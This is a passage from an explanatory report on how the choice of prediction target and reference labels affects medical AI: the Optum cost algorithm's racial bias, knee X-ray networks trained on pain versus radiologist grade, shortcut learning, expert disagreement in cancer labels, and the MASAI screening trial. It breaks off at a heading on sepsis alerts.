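Obermeyer and colleagues sent their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, though the measure of success was again a count of chronic conditions.

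The paper doesn't name the manufacturer. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sold the software. It also reported that New York regulators had told the company to stop using the algorithm or show that it was sound. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the regulators objected to "relying on historic spending to triage and diagnose current patients".

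Optum defended the product by the criterion it was built to meet. In a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News, it welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". It called their conclusions misleading because it intended the model to be one of many pieces of information used to select patients. The model did predict cost well, but nobody had disputed that. Optum's point about intended use implies that some of the responsibility lies with the hospital, which had used a cut-off on this score to identify patients for enrolment.

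Other companies used the study to distinguish their own products. Arcadia, a health data company, agreed that the bias followed naturally from training on cost alone. It promoted a score that combines predictions of cost, avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, tested two of its own risk models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and reported no indication of racial bias under the definition it used. Such a result depends on what the tester compares the scores with, as the Optum case shows.

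In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination through software that supports decisions about patient care. The rule requires health care organisations to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they identify under it, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains. They don't have to identify every tool whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait only indirectly. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it under this rule. But a search for tools that use race would have missed it, because the manufacturer had left race out. Such a search checks only a tool's inputs, while this algorithm's fault was in the target it was trained to predict.

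In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced the end of "disparate-impact liability" under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Those rules had covered practices that were discriminatory in purpose or effect, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. A cost target can disadvantage Black patients without anyone intending it, so cases like this one will be harder to challenge under the new rules. The organisations that buy the software may have to find more of these cases themselves. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, urges their leaders to demand transparency from vendors and provides a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase.

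### How people choose targets

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education about how they had chosen targets in past projects. Most had to use data collected for another purpose. They would try a target, look at the results, then adjust or replace it. They wanted a target that captured the intended concept and that they could also predict accurately, explain simply, reuse elsewhere and obtain with the resources they had.

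Several of them had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, and one used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead. They were more flexible about whether the target captured the concept. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance, unlike validity, is easy to reduce to a single number.

One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. It proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements the model already used as inputs. That made the task easier but left it unclear whether the model had found anything new. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said the problem would matter more in a clinic.

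Another data scientist abandoned a project even though the model accurately predicted test results for coeliac disease. The model was meant for everyone who came to a general clinic, but only patients who already looked sick to their doctors had been tested, and the data scientist found no way around this. The researchers recruited interviewees from their professional networks, so the study shows how such decisions happen but not how common they are.

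Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, studied the same pull towards performance in an experiment. They asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to choose targets for models that would find students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each task, participants could use one of ten yes-or-no survey outcomes or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The mental health outcomes ranged from frequent worry about mental health to frequent handwashing. The software quickly trained a model on any target they picked and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it caught. Guo and colleagues had chosen the outcomes so that the more relevant ones tended to be harder to predict.

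Each participant did two tasks, using a different version of the software for each. Of the four versions, one made no recommendations, one ranked targets by sensitivity, one ranked them by a language model's estimate of how close they were in meaning to the goal, and one considered both relevance and sensitivity. With the first two, participants chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant than those chosen with the other two. Participants without recommendations typically started with relevant targets and drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity.

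The same language model supplied the relevance scores used to judge the final choices, which could have favoured the versions that displayed those scores. Guo and colleagues therefore recalculated relevance from the participants' own judgments. The overall pattern held, but the difference between no recommendations and recommendations based on both criteria was no longer statistically significant. The experiment also had no group that waited long for results, so it can't show that fast feedback caused the drift. Experts in student welfare might have resisted the drift better than the participants did.

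In a questionnaire after each task, participants rated their chosen targets as moderately relevant, whichever version they used. Those who picked the less relevant targets were about as satisfied and confident as the others.

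## Knee X-rays matched to the radiologist's grade or the patient's pain

Osteoarthritis damages the cartilage and bone of a joint. Radiologists rate its severity in the knee by giving each X-ray a Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which developers can train a network to predict. But the grade explains little of patients' reported pain, or why Black patients report more of it. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on patients' own pain reports instead. The network's score accounted for nearly five times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did. Other researchers have since used X-rays from the same source to show how easily a network can learn to predict its target from irrelevant features.

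### What the grade leaves out

Kellgren and Lawrence proposed their scale in 1957. It runs from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe disease) (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016, *Classifications in Brief*). The radiologist looks for osteophytes (bony spurs), a narrowed gap between the bones, hardened bone and misshapen bone ends. Grade 2, the usual cut-off for osteoarthritis, requires definite osteophytes and possible narrowing of the gap.

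The Kellgren-Lawrence scale cannot record cases where a patient has pain and visible cartilage loss but no osteophytes. It also leaves out arthritis behind the kneecap. Readers often disagree about the grade, partly because researchers have used at least five different descriptions of the scale. Pierson and colleagues add that Kellgren and Lawrence developed it in white British populations, so it may miss causes of pain that are more common in other groups. Still, Kohn and colleagues reported in 2016 that some insurers required the grade before approving a knee replacement.

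The radiologist's grade often doesn't match the patient's pain. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues found substantial pain in 19.4% of their test cases with grade 0, while 26.9% of those with grade 4 did not reach the same pain threshold.

A network trained to reproduce the grade inherits these omissions. If two knees differ only in a painful feature that the scale ignores, they have the same target, so training pushes the network to give them the same output. Pierson and colleagues trained such a network to check their methods. It did very well by the criterion it was trained on, explaining 87% of the variance in radiologists' grades. But the grades explained only 10% of the variance in pain, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would also explain only 10%.

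### Training on reported pain

Pierson and colleagues used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The 4,172 patients in their analysis had answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the other patients, 97% of whom were white.

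Black patients might have more damage inside the knee, or the same damage might hurt them more because of factors outside it, such as stress. The first explanation favours physical therapy or surgery, and the second favours psychological and social support. Earlier studies had compared patients with the same grade and found that most of the gap in pain remained, which suggested causes outside the knee. That inference holds only if the grade captures all the damage that causes pain.

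The researchers trained their network on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 from other patients. For each X-ray, the loss was

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²,

where Y is the reported pain score, the Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Pierson and colleagues included that part to steer the network towards medically meaningful features. Pain was therefore the main target but not the only one, although they selected the final version of the network by its error on pain alone.

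They then fitted a regression to the test patients:

pain = a + b × severity + c × group.

Here "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, so c is the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients with the same severity. The researchers measured severity first by the radiologist's grade and then by the network's score, and repeated the analysis for income and education.

| Patients compared | Gap in pain, in points | Gap left after adjusting for the grade | Gap left after adjusting for the network's score |
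|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's score for 43% (95% confidence interval, 33% to 56%). The result was almost the same when the researchers sorted the network's scores into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, so the advantage didn't come from the network's finer scale.

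Neither measure predicts an individual patient's pain well. The network's score explained 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Pain scores had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and an R² of 0.16 reduces the typical error only to about 15. Some of that error comes from the questionnaire, since Hill, Byrum and colleagues note that changes in a patient's score are reliably detectable only if they are at least 20 points. A measure this imprecise can still account for much of a gap between groups, because individual errors largely average out over many patients.

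### Retraining without Black patients

The pain-trained network accounted for more of the racial gap in pain when its training data included Black patients. Pierson and colleagues retrained the network after removing all Black patients, and compared it with networks trained on five sets of the same size from which they had removed other patients at random. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologist's grade did, while the others averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade.

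The researchers also simulated how measuring osteoarthritis severity by the network's score instead of the grade would change who might be considered for a knee replacement. They counted a knee as potentially eligible if it had both severe pain and severe osteoarthritis, and they kept the total number of knees classed as severe the same. Among Black patients, the share of knees that were potentially eligible rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that had severe pain but were not eligible fell from 51% to 40%.

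Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative. They had no record of how surgeons reached their decisions, and they couldn't test whether using the score would improve patients' outcomes. Formal guidelines for surgery require only some evidence of damage on the X-ray, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery.

### Predicting beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained simple networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoid refried beans or beer, which a knee cannot plausibly reveal. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Hill and colleagues traced these results to several confounding variables related to both the image and the patient's diet. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and the networks used ResNet-18, the same basic design as the pain network.

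One likely way for a network to predict from an X-ray whether a patient avoids beer is to recognise the clinic where it was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the clinical centre an X-ray in this collection came from with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. As an invented example, suppose two clinics each X-ray 100 patients, and 70 patients at the first and 40 at the second avoid beer. A network that recognised only the clinic, and gave everyone at the first a higher score, would have an AUROC of 0.65.

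The clinic is then a shortcut, since it predicts diet but gives no information about the knee. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists medical examples, including networks that detect a collapsed lung from the drain doctors inserted to treat it. A network that relies on a shortcut has not malfunctioned, because the loss function does not specify which features should produce the output.

Many different rules can therefore satisfy the same success criterion. Suppose that in the training data a certain kind of bone damage, d, always occurs together with a certain clinic's marker, m, and that each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The rule

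prediction = w × d + (1 − w) × m

gives the same predictions, and so the same loss, for every value of w. A network could rely on the damage, the marker or any mixture. Telling these rules apart takes cases in which damage and marker do not occur together, such as X-rays from a clinic the network has never encountered.

Hill, Koback and Schilling conclude that preprocessing the images cannot simply remove the shortcuts their networks used. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the confounders included differences in X-ray equipment and site markers, and a network prevented from using one pattern would learn another.

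### Could the pain network rely on shortcuts?

The beer result shows that predicting something from an X-ray better than chance is weak evidence of a medical finding, but it doesn't show that the pain network used shortcuts. Knee damage is an obvious cause of knee pain, and Pierson and colleagues had run several checks for other explanations.

In their best check for whether the network was relying on differences between clinics, the researchers trained it on four of the five recruitment sites, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each site. A learned link between one clinic's equipment and its patients' pain should be of little use at a new clinic. On average, the network's score still explained 13% of the variance in pain at the unfamiliar site, against 10% for the radiologist's grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, against 7%. This makes it very unlikely that recognising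 the clinic explains the whole result. It may explain some of it, since 31% is less than the original 43%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 31% is an average over separate sites and those networks had fewer patients to learn from.

This check can't detect a shortcut that works at every site. Body weight, for example, shows on an X-ray and is related to pain everywhere. The researchers therefore tested whether the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for weight, age, sex, recruitment site, past injuries, drinking and other variables. The score's coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so most of the relationship remained. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each of four weight bands.

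Race is harder to rule out as an explanation for the score. *SHORTKIT-ML* notes that researchers have recovered demographic attributes from networks' internal representations of medical images, so a network trained to predict pain could have learned to recognise race. Pierson and colleagues found that their score still predicted pain, with a coefficient of 0.83, after they adjusted for race, income and education. The score also outperformed the radiologist's grade among Black patients and among other patients separately. These results rule out a network that only recognises race, because such a network's score would be unrelated to pain within each group.

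They don't rule out a mixture. In the regression above, the gap that remains is

c = (gap in pain) − b × (gap in severity score).

Suppose real damage lowers Black patients' scores by 2 points on average, and the network subtracts 3 more whenever an X-ray looks like a Black patient's. Within each group, the score would still follow the damage, so b could be close to 1. The regression would then attribute about 5 points of the racial gap to the knee, although knee damage accounts for only 2.

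In the retraining experiment, a network trained without Black patients had almost no opportunity to link being Black with pain, yet it accounted for more than twice as much of the gap as the grade did. A race shortcut is therefore a poor explanation for that part of the improvement. Including Black patients improved the result further, but the experiment can't show why. The network may have learned kinds of damage that are more common among them, as Pierson and colleagues suppose, or it may have learned to recognise race.

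To check for image artefacts, the researchers covered small regions of the X-ray in turn and mapped how much the prediction changed. Their example map highlights the correct knee and the space between its bones. Such maps are limited evidence because they show where a network is sensitive, but not which property of that region it uses. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from eye photographs. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the proportions of the optic disc, but the disc's overall size is not a sign of the disease. Size still strongly affected the predictions of a network trained on the disc alone, even though the network was using the medically relevant part of the picture. The refried-bean network was also presented with maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls spurious.

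In 2023, Hill, Byrum and colleagues had taken a more direct precaution by cropping each X-ray to a square around one knee, partly to exclude marks left by particular clinics. Their network still explained 14% of the variance in pain. This suggests that marks near the edge of the image are not essential for predicting pain, though differences in equipment can affect the whole image.

The checks make it likely that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade misses, but it is less certain that the 43% figure measures how much of the racial gap originates in the knee. Pierson and colleagues could not identify the features their network used, and all the features radiologists had recorded explained only 73% of the variation in its score. The rest could include undiagnosed damage, shortcuts or both. This matters for patients considering surgery, because a new joint can relieve pain from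 a damaged knee but not pain that the network inferred from something else.

### Evidence from other patients

Pierson and colleagues said that their findings needed validation in independent populations. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable collection of X-rays and pain scores from 83,011 patients, 40% of them Black, at four hospitals. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black patients reported average pain of 4.7 and white patients 3.6.

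In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction* (2025), Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues trained networks on 33,138 images from these records. The networks' predictions missed the reported pain by about 2 points on average, with similar errors across racial groups. Errors could be similar whether the networks' scores explain much of the racial gap or very little of it, and the study didn't test which.

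In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 of the patients into three clusters by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the cluster with high pain relative to X-ray grade, and about 30% of each of the other two. This confirms the mismatch between grade and pain in a separate population, but it doesn't show whether anything in the X-rays explains it.

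Repeating the 2021 comparison on the Emory patients would also require radiologists to grade at least a sample of the X-rays. The existing grades came from a network trained to reproduce the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. In an earlier test, the network matched the recorded grade for 75.9% of knees, but Price and colleagues did not systematically check its grades for the Emory patients. Without that check, a pain-trained network might outperform the grades partly because some of them were wrong.

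## Cancer defined by radiologists, by biopsy or by later harm

Patients cannot report a tumour that has yet to cause symptoms, so developers who train software to find cancer on scans need another source for the right answers. They can use a radiologist's reading of the scan, a pathologist's examination of tissue under a microscope, or a record of how the disease later developed. These reference standards often give different results. Pathologists find cancers that radiologists overlooked, and some of what pathologists call cancer would never have harmed the patient.

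### What each standard costs

Radiologists' readings are the easiest labels to get because hospitals produce them in routine care, but they contain many errors. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on prostate MRI in which the areas radiologists outlined as suspicious had a false positive rate of 32% to 50%. Radiologists also missed up to 34% of aggressive cancers in men who later had their prostate removed.

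A biopsy is stronger evidence, but the needle samples only a small part of the prostate. Bhattacharya and colleagues had both biopsy results and an analysis of the whole prostate after surgery for 89 suspicious areas, and the two agreed on 69. Examining the whole prostate avoids this sampling error, but it is possible only for patients who have it removed, and pathologists rarely have time to outline every patch of cancer.

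The later course of the disease takes longest to establish. If a radiologist declares a mammogram clear, it can take a year or more to find out whether that was right. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe how it would have developed. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* explains that the best standard for cancer requires extensive follow-up, tissue diagnosis, molecular tests and clinical outcomes. Developers often settle for a "ground truth" based on expert opinion.

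### Four kinds of label for the same scans

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters. They had MRI scans of 115 men whose prostates surgeons at Stanford later removed. Laboratory staff cut each prostate into slices that lined up with the scan, using a mould 3D-printed from the patient's own MRI. Software then matched the slices to the scan, so that the researchers could transfer an outline from the tissue to the image. This gave them four kinds of label for the same scans:

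- Radiologist labels were areas that a radiologist had outlined on the MRI and that the tissue confirmed as cancer.
- Pathologist labels were areas that a pathologist had outlined on the slices.
- Lesion-level software labels came from a "digital pathologist", a network that other researchers had trained to grade prostate tissue. Each lesion counted as wholly aggressive or wholly indolent, meaning slow-growing.
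- Pixel-level software labels came from the same network but graded every point separately, so one lesion could be partly aggressive and partly indolent.

The radiologist labels differed greatly from the other three. Their outlines had Dice coefficients of only 0.24 to 0.28 against the tissue-based labels. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The lesions the radiologists outlined averaged about 68% of the volume of the pathologist's, and in 11% of the men they outlined nothing although the tissue contained significant cancer. These differences are partly due to the limits of MRI, because the radiologists had only the scan to work from.

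The researchers trained four network designs on 75 of the men, once with each kind of label, which made 16 networks. They tested the networks on the other 40 men, who also had all four kinds of label, so they could score every network against every kind. The scores for each design and measure form a four-by-four table, with a row for each kind of label used in training and a column for each kind used in scoring.

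Each column of the table uses the same test labels, so reading down a column compares the training labels. Reading along a row can mislead because some labels are easier to match than others. All the networks' outlines overlapped most with the radiologist labels, whichever labels they had trained on, because the cancers that radiologists notice are the most visible ones on MRI. A developer with only one kind of label can fill in only one cell, where the training and test labels match, and can't make either comparison.

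The table below gives results for SPCNet, the design that did best overall. The last column comes from a separate group of 160 men with cancer, whose only labels were radiologist labels confirmed by biopsy.

| Labels used in training | AUROC against pathologist labels | Dice overlap with pathologist labels | AUROC against radiologist labels, other men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
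| Pathologist | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Software, lesion level | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Software, pixel level | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

When tested against the pathologist's outlines, the network trained on lesion-level software labels had the best AUROC, 0.05 above the one trained on radiologist labels. The network trained on the pathologist's own labels had the best overlap, but by only 0.02. The network trained on radiologist labels did best when the test also used radiologist labels. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that this test favours that network, and that radiologist labels leave out some real cancers. If a network finds a cancer the radiologist missed, the test counts it as a false positive.

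These differences are small for a study of this size. AUROC varied by about 0.2 from one patient to the next, so an average over 40 men has a standard error of about 0.03. The other designs give some support. The lesion-level software labels did better than the radiologist labels in all four designs, by between 0.01 and 0.12, and the pathologist labels did better than the radiologist labels in three. One of those three results is fragile, because the U-Net design scored 0.90 with radiologist labels and 0.85 with pathologist labels in the 2021 preprint of *Bridging the gap*, but 0.84 and 0.87 in the journal version. The study is fair evidence that tissue-based labels improve agreement with pathology, but weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

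The labels had a clearer effect on indolent cancer. For the three kinds of label that graded whole lesions, the researchers called a lesion aggressive if at least 1% of it looked aggressive. This guarded against missing dangerous cancers, but it left only 3 to 13 indolent lesions in each training set, compared with 33 under the pixel-level labels. In the separate group of men, the SPCNet trained on pixel-level labels had an average sensitivity of 33% for indolent cancer, while the other three had 2% or less because they were trained on too few examples to learn the category.

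Even the tissue-based labels depended on a judgment about which cancers matter. The researchers discarded lesions smaller than 250 cubic millimetres, which are hard to see on MRI and had been considered clinically insignificant in earlier studies. Among the 40 men in the test set, this removed 493 of the lesions the pathologist had identified, most of them tiny, and kept 44.

### When experts disagree

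Radiologists disagree with one another, and so do pathologists. Developers often ask several experts to label each case and keep the majority answer. A vote of 3 to 2 produces the same label as a vote of 5 to 0, so a model that contradicts either label gets the same penalty in testing.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that high scores are almost impossible for an expert on a test where experts often disagree. Suppose a share p of experts would give the majority answer on a certain kind of case, and each expert answers independently. If the majority answer counts as correct, another expert from the same pool has an expected accuracy of p. That expert has about one chance in 60,000 of getting at least 80 out of 100 cases right if p is 0.6, but a 99% chance if p is 0.9.

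Suppose that in a test of 100 X-rays, all radiologists agree on 50, and only 60% agree on each of the other 50. A typical radiologist will match the majority on 50 + 30 = 80 of them. A system that matches the majority on 40 of the clear cases and 40 of the disputed ones also scores 80%, and its developers could announce that it performs as well as a radiologist. But it gets ten X-rays wrong that every radiologist gets right.

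The system in this example beats the radiologist on disputed cases, so p isn't a strict upper limit. A system can learn which answer most experts prefer and give it every time, but it still wouldn't always match the majority of a small panel. If 60% of radiologists would say yes, a random panel of five will return a majority for no about 32% of the time, so a system that always gives the more popular answer would match the panel in about 68% of these cases.

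Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in a set of chest X-rays labeled by five radiologists and read by three others as a test. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five were unanimous and 63% where the five had split 3 to 2. They also compared the three radiologists with language models that accept images, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive results that are correct. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66, so they appear about equal, but on the unanimous cases the radiologists led by 0.35. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%.

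A second analysis, of about 200,000 German mammograms, is less informative because it had no independent reader. The researchers instead picked one of each image's existing labels at random and used it as the human reading. Human accuracy fell to 67% on images where the first two doctors had disagreed and a third opinion settled the label, but the method guaranteed a figure of about 67%, since two of the three labels matched the majority.

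Skin disease adds another kind of uncertainty, because a dermatologist often gives a list of possible diagnoses. Standard evaluation reduces several experts' lists to one label. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) instead use the lists to estimate how probable each condition is and how uncertain those probabilities are. They draw many plausible sets of probabilities, score the system against each, and average the results. If eczema were the leading diagnosis in 70 of 100 draws, a system that answered "eczema" would get 0.7 for that case instead of 1. They found that much of their dataset had substantial uncertainty, and that standard evaluation severely overestimated performance.

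Both methods depend on experts disagreeing when they are unsure. Neither can reveal an error that all the experts share, such as a tumour that none of them could see on the scan.

### Hospital managers who questioned the labels

Buyers of AI tools can run into the same difficulty. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, fully report the 11-month study that MIT Sloan Management Review summarised. In 2019 they observed 23 managers, all doctors or medically trained specialists, in the radiology department of a US hospital. The managers were assessing tools that estimated children's bone age, outlined brain tumours, sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and judged breast lesions on mammograms or ultrasound.

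At first the managers checked each tool's reported AUROC and the qualifications of whoever had labelled the data. After all five tools disappointed them in the hospital's own pilots, they began to ask how the labels had been produced. They learned that the radiologists who read images for the mammogram tool's developers had not looked at the patients' earlier mammograms. The developers had wanted a fair comparison with the software, but radiologists regard skipping this step in clinical practice as malpractice.

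The managers' own standard was also open to question. The developers of the two breast tools had used biopsy results and, for the ultrasound tool, also a doctor's diagnosis a year later. In its pilots, the hospital relied on a single radiologist's judgment for most cases, so when the tool and the radiologist disagreed, either could be wrong. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" said one manager. Another objected that results for breast cancer meant little without at least a year of follow-up, which the pilots didn't have.

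The hospital took the bone age, brain tumour and chest X-ray tools further, while the future of the two breast tools stayed unclear. This was reasonable without a reliable accuracy figure. The managers thought their existing brain tumour measurements were so poor that almost any tool would improve on them. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, so a wrong answer would do limited damage. Neither reason applied to a tool that classified breast lesions as malignant or benign.

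### Why biopsy labels can add to overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of an abnormality that meets the pathologist's definition of cancer but would never cause symptoms or death. It differs from a false alarm because the biopsy confirms the finding. The patient may then have surgery or other treatment that cannot help them.

Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, a researcher on cancer screening, argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019 that AI could make overdiagnosis worse. They restated the argument the next month in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. Developers train such systems on images labelled "cancer" or "not cancer" according to pathologists' findings. Adamson and Welch expect the systems to become good at spotting subtle abnormalities, which will lead to more biopsies. Pathologists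 will then have to judge smaller and more ambiguous irregularities, where they disagree most and where harmless cancers are most common. Cancer World's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* also reports their argument that faster and cheaper image reading may encourage doctors to order more scans.

Testing a system against biopsy results doesn't show whether the cancers it finds would ever cause harm. If it finds ten extra cancers that biopsies confirm, all ten count as correct, even if four would never have caused symptoms. A biopsy records what cells look like on one day, but Adamson and Welch, quoted in Healthcare IT News, say the clinical interest is in "a dynamic process".

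Their remedy is to have a diverse panel of pathologists examine every biopsy used in training and sort the biopsies into three categories: all agree it is cancer, all agree it isn't, or they disagree. A system trained on these labels could tell a patient that a lesion falls in the third category, where less invasive treatment might be worth considering. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* discusses the proposal for melanoma alongside alternatives such as consensus meetings and molecular tests, and finds it unclear which would be best for training AI.

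The proposal would preserve information that a majority vote discards, but it would take several pathologists' time for each biopsy. Disagreement among pathologists is also only a proxy for harmlessness. A panel can agree that a slow-growing tumour is cancer, and the patient may still die of something else before it causes trouble. Checking whether the middle category has a better outlook would require long-term follow-up, the most expensive of the three standards.

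### What the MASAI trial measured

Screening trials can test Adamson and Welch's concern because they compare similar groups of women over time. The largest body of randomised evidence on AI in breast screening comes from the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which included about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

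It also led to 29% more detected cancers, but a detection rate counts harmless cancers as well as dangerous ones. The interval cancer rate instead counts cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. A cancer that would never cause symptoms is unlikely to become an interval cancer, so detecting more such cancers should barely change the interval cancer rate.

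In January 2026, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reporting 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support. The table combines their figures with detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Cancers per 1,000 women | Standard reading | AI-supported reading | Difference |
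|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 | +1.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 | −0.21 |

The fall in interval cancers, from 93 cases to 82, could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. They also found fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers in the AI group, but present these differences as descriptive.

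For every 1,000 women, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers and may have prevented 0.2 interval cancers. The other 1.2 probably include some that would have appeared at the next screening or after the two years, and some that would never have appeared. These two rates can't show how many were of each kind.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from the same counts, so it is not more direct evidence of benefit. Dividing the cancers detected at screening by all the cancers in the table gives 5.0 ÷ 6.76, or 74%, for standard reading and 6.4 ÷ 7.95, or 80.5%, with AI. If the interval cancer rate had not fallen, sensitivity with AI would still have been 6.4 ÷ 8.16, or 78%. Most of the rise therefore comes from the extra detections, and overdiagnosed cancers would have contributed to it as much as any others.

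The expert panel considers the extra cancers a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness gives this view some support, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, many of which may never spread. Their small size is weaker evidence, because a screening programme would find small cancers without spread whether it was catching dangerous tumours early or picking up harmless ones.

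Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers, so a modest fall in their number does not mean the AI failed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland and found no visible abnormality in 69% of cases. If the Swedish cases were similar, even perfect reading would have reduced interval cancers by only about a third.

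*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose with AI in everyday screening, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. These comparisons were not randomised, and both supporters and critics of AI screening would predict higher detection rates.

A newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, uses AI to decide who needs a further scan. Among women whose mammograms were clear but whom the AI rated as high risk, those who had an additional MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure" (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). This effect, in a group selected for high risk, is much larger than MASAI's, but it doesn't show how many of the cancers found by MRI would have stayed harmless.

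To estimate overdiagnosis, researchers would have to follow both groups through several more screening rounds. If AI had only found cancers sooner, the standard group's total would gradually catch up, whereas a lasting excess in the AI group would suggest overdiagnosis. The comparison works only while the standard group is screened without AI, but many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce it. England started a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With that many women, researchers could tell much more reliably whether interval cancers fall, if they keep counting them after the screening ends.

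## Sepsis alerts scored before or after doctors act

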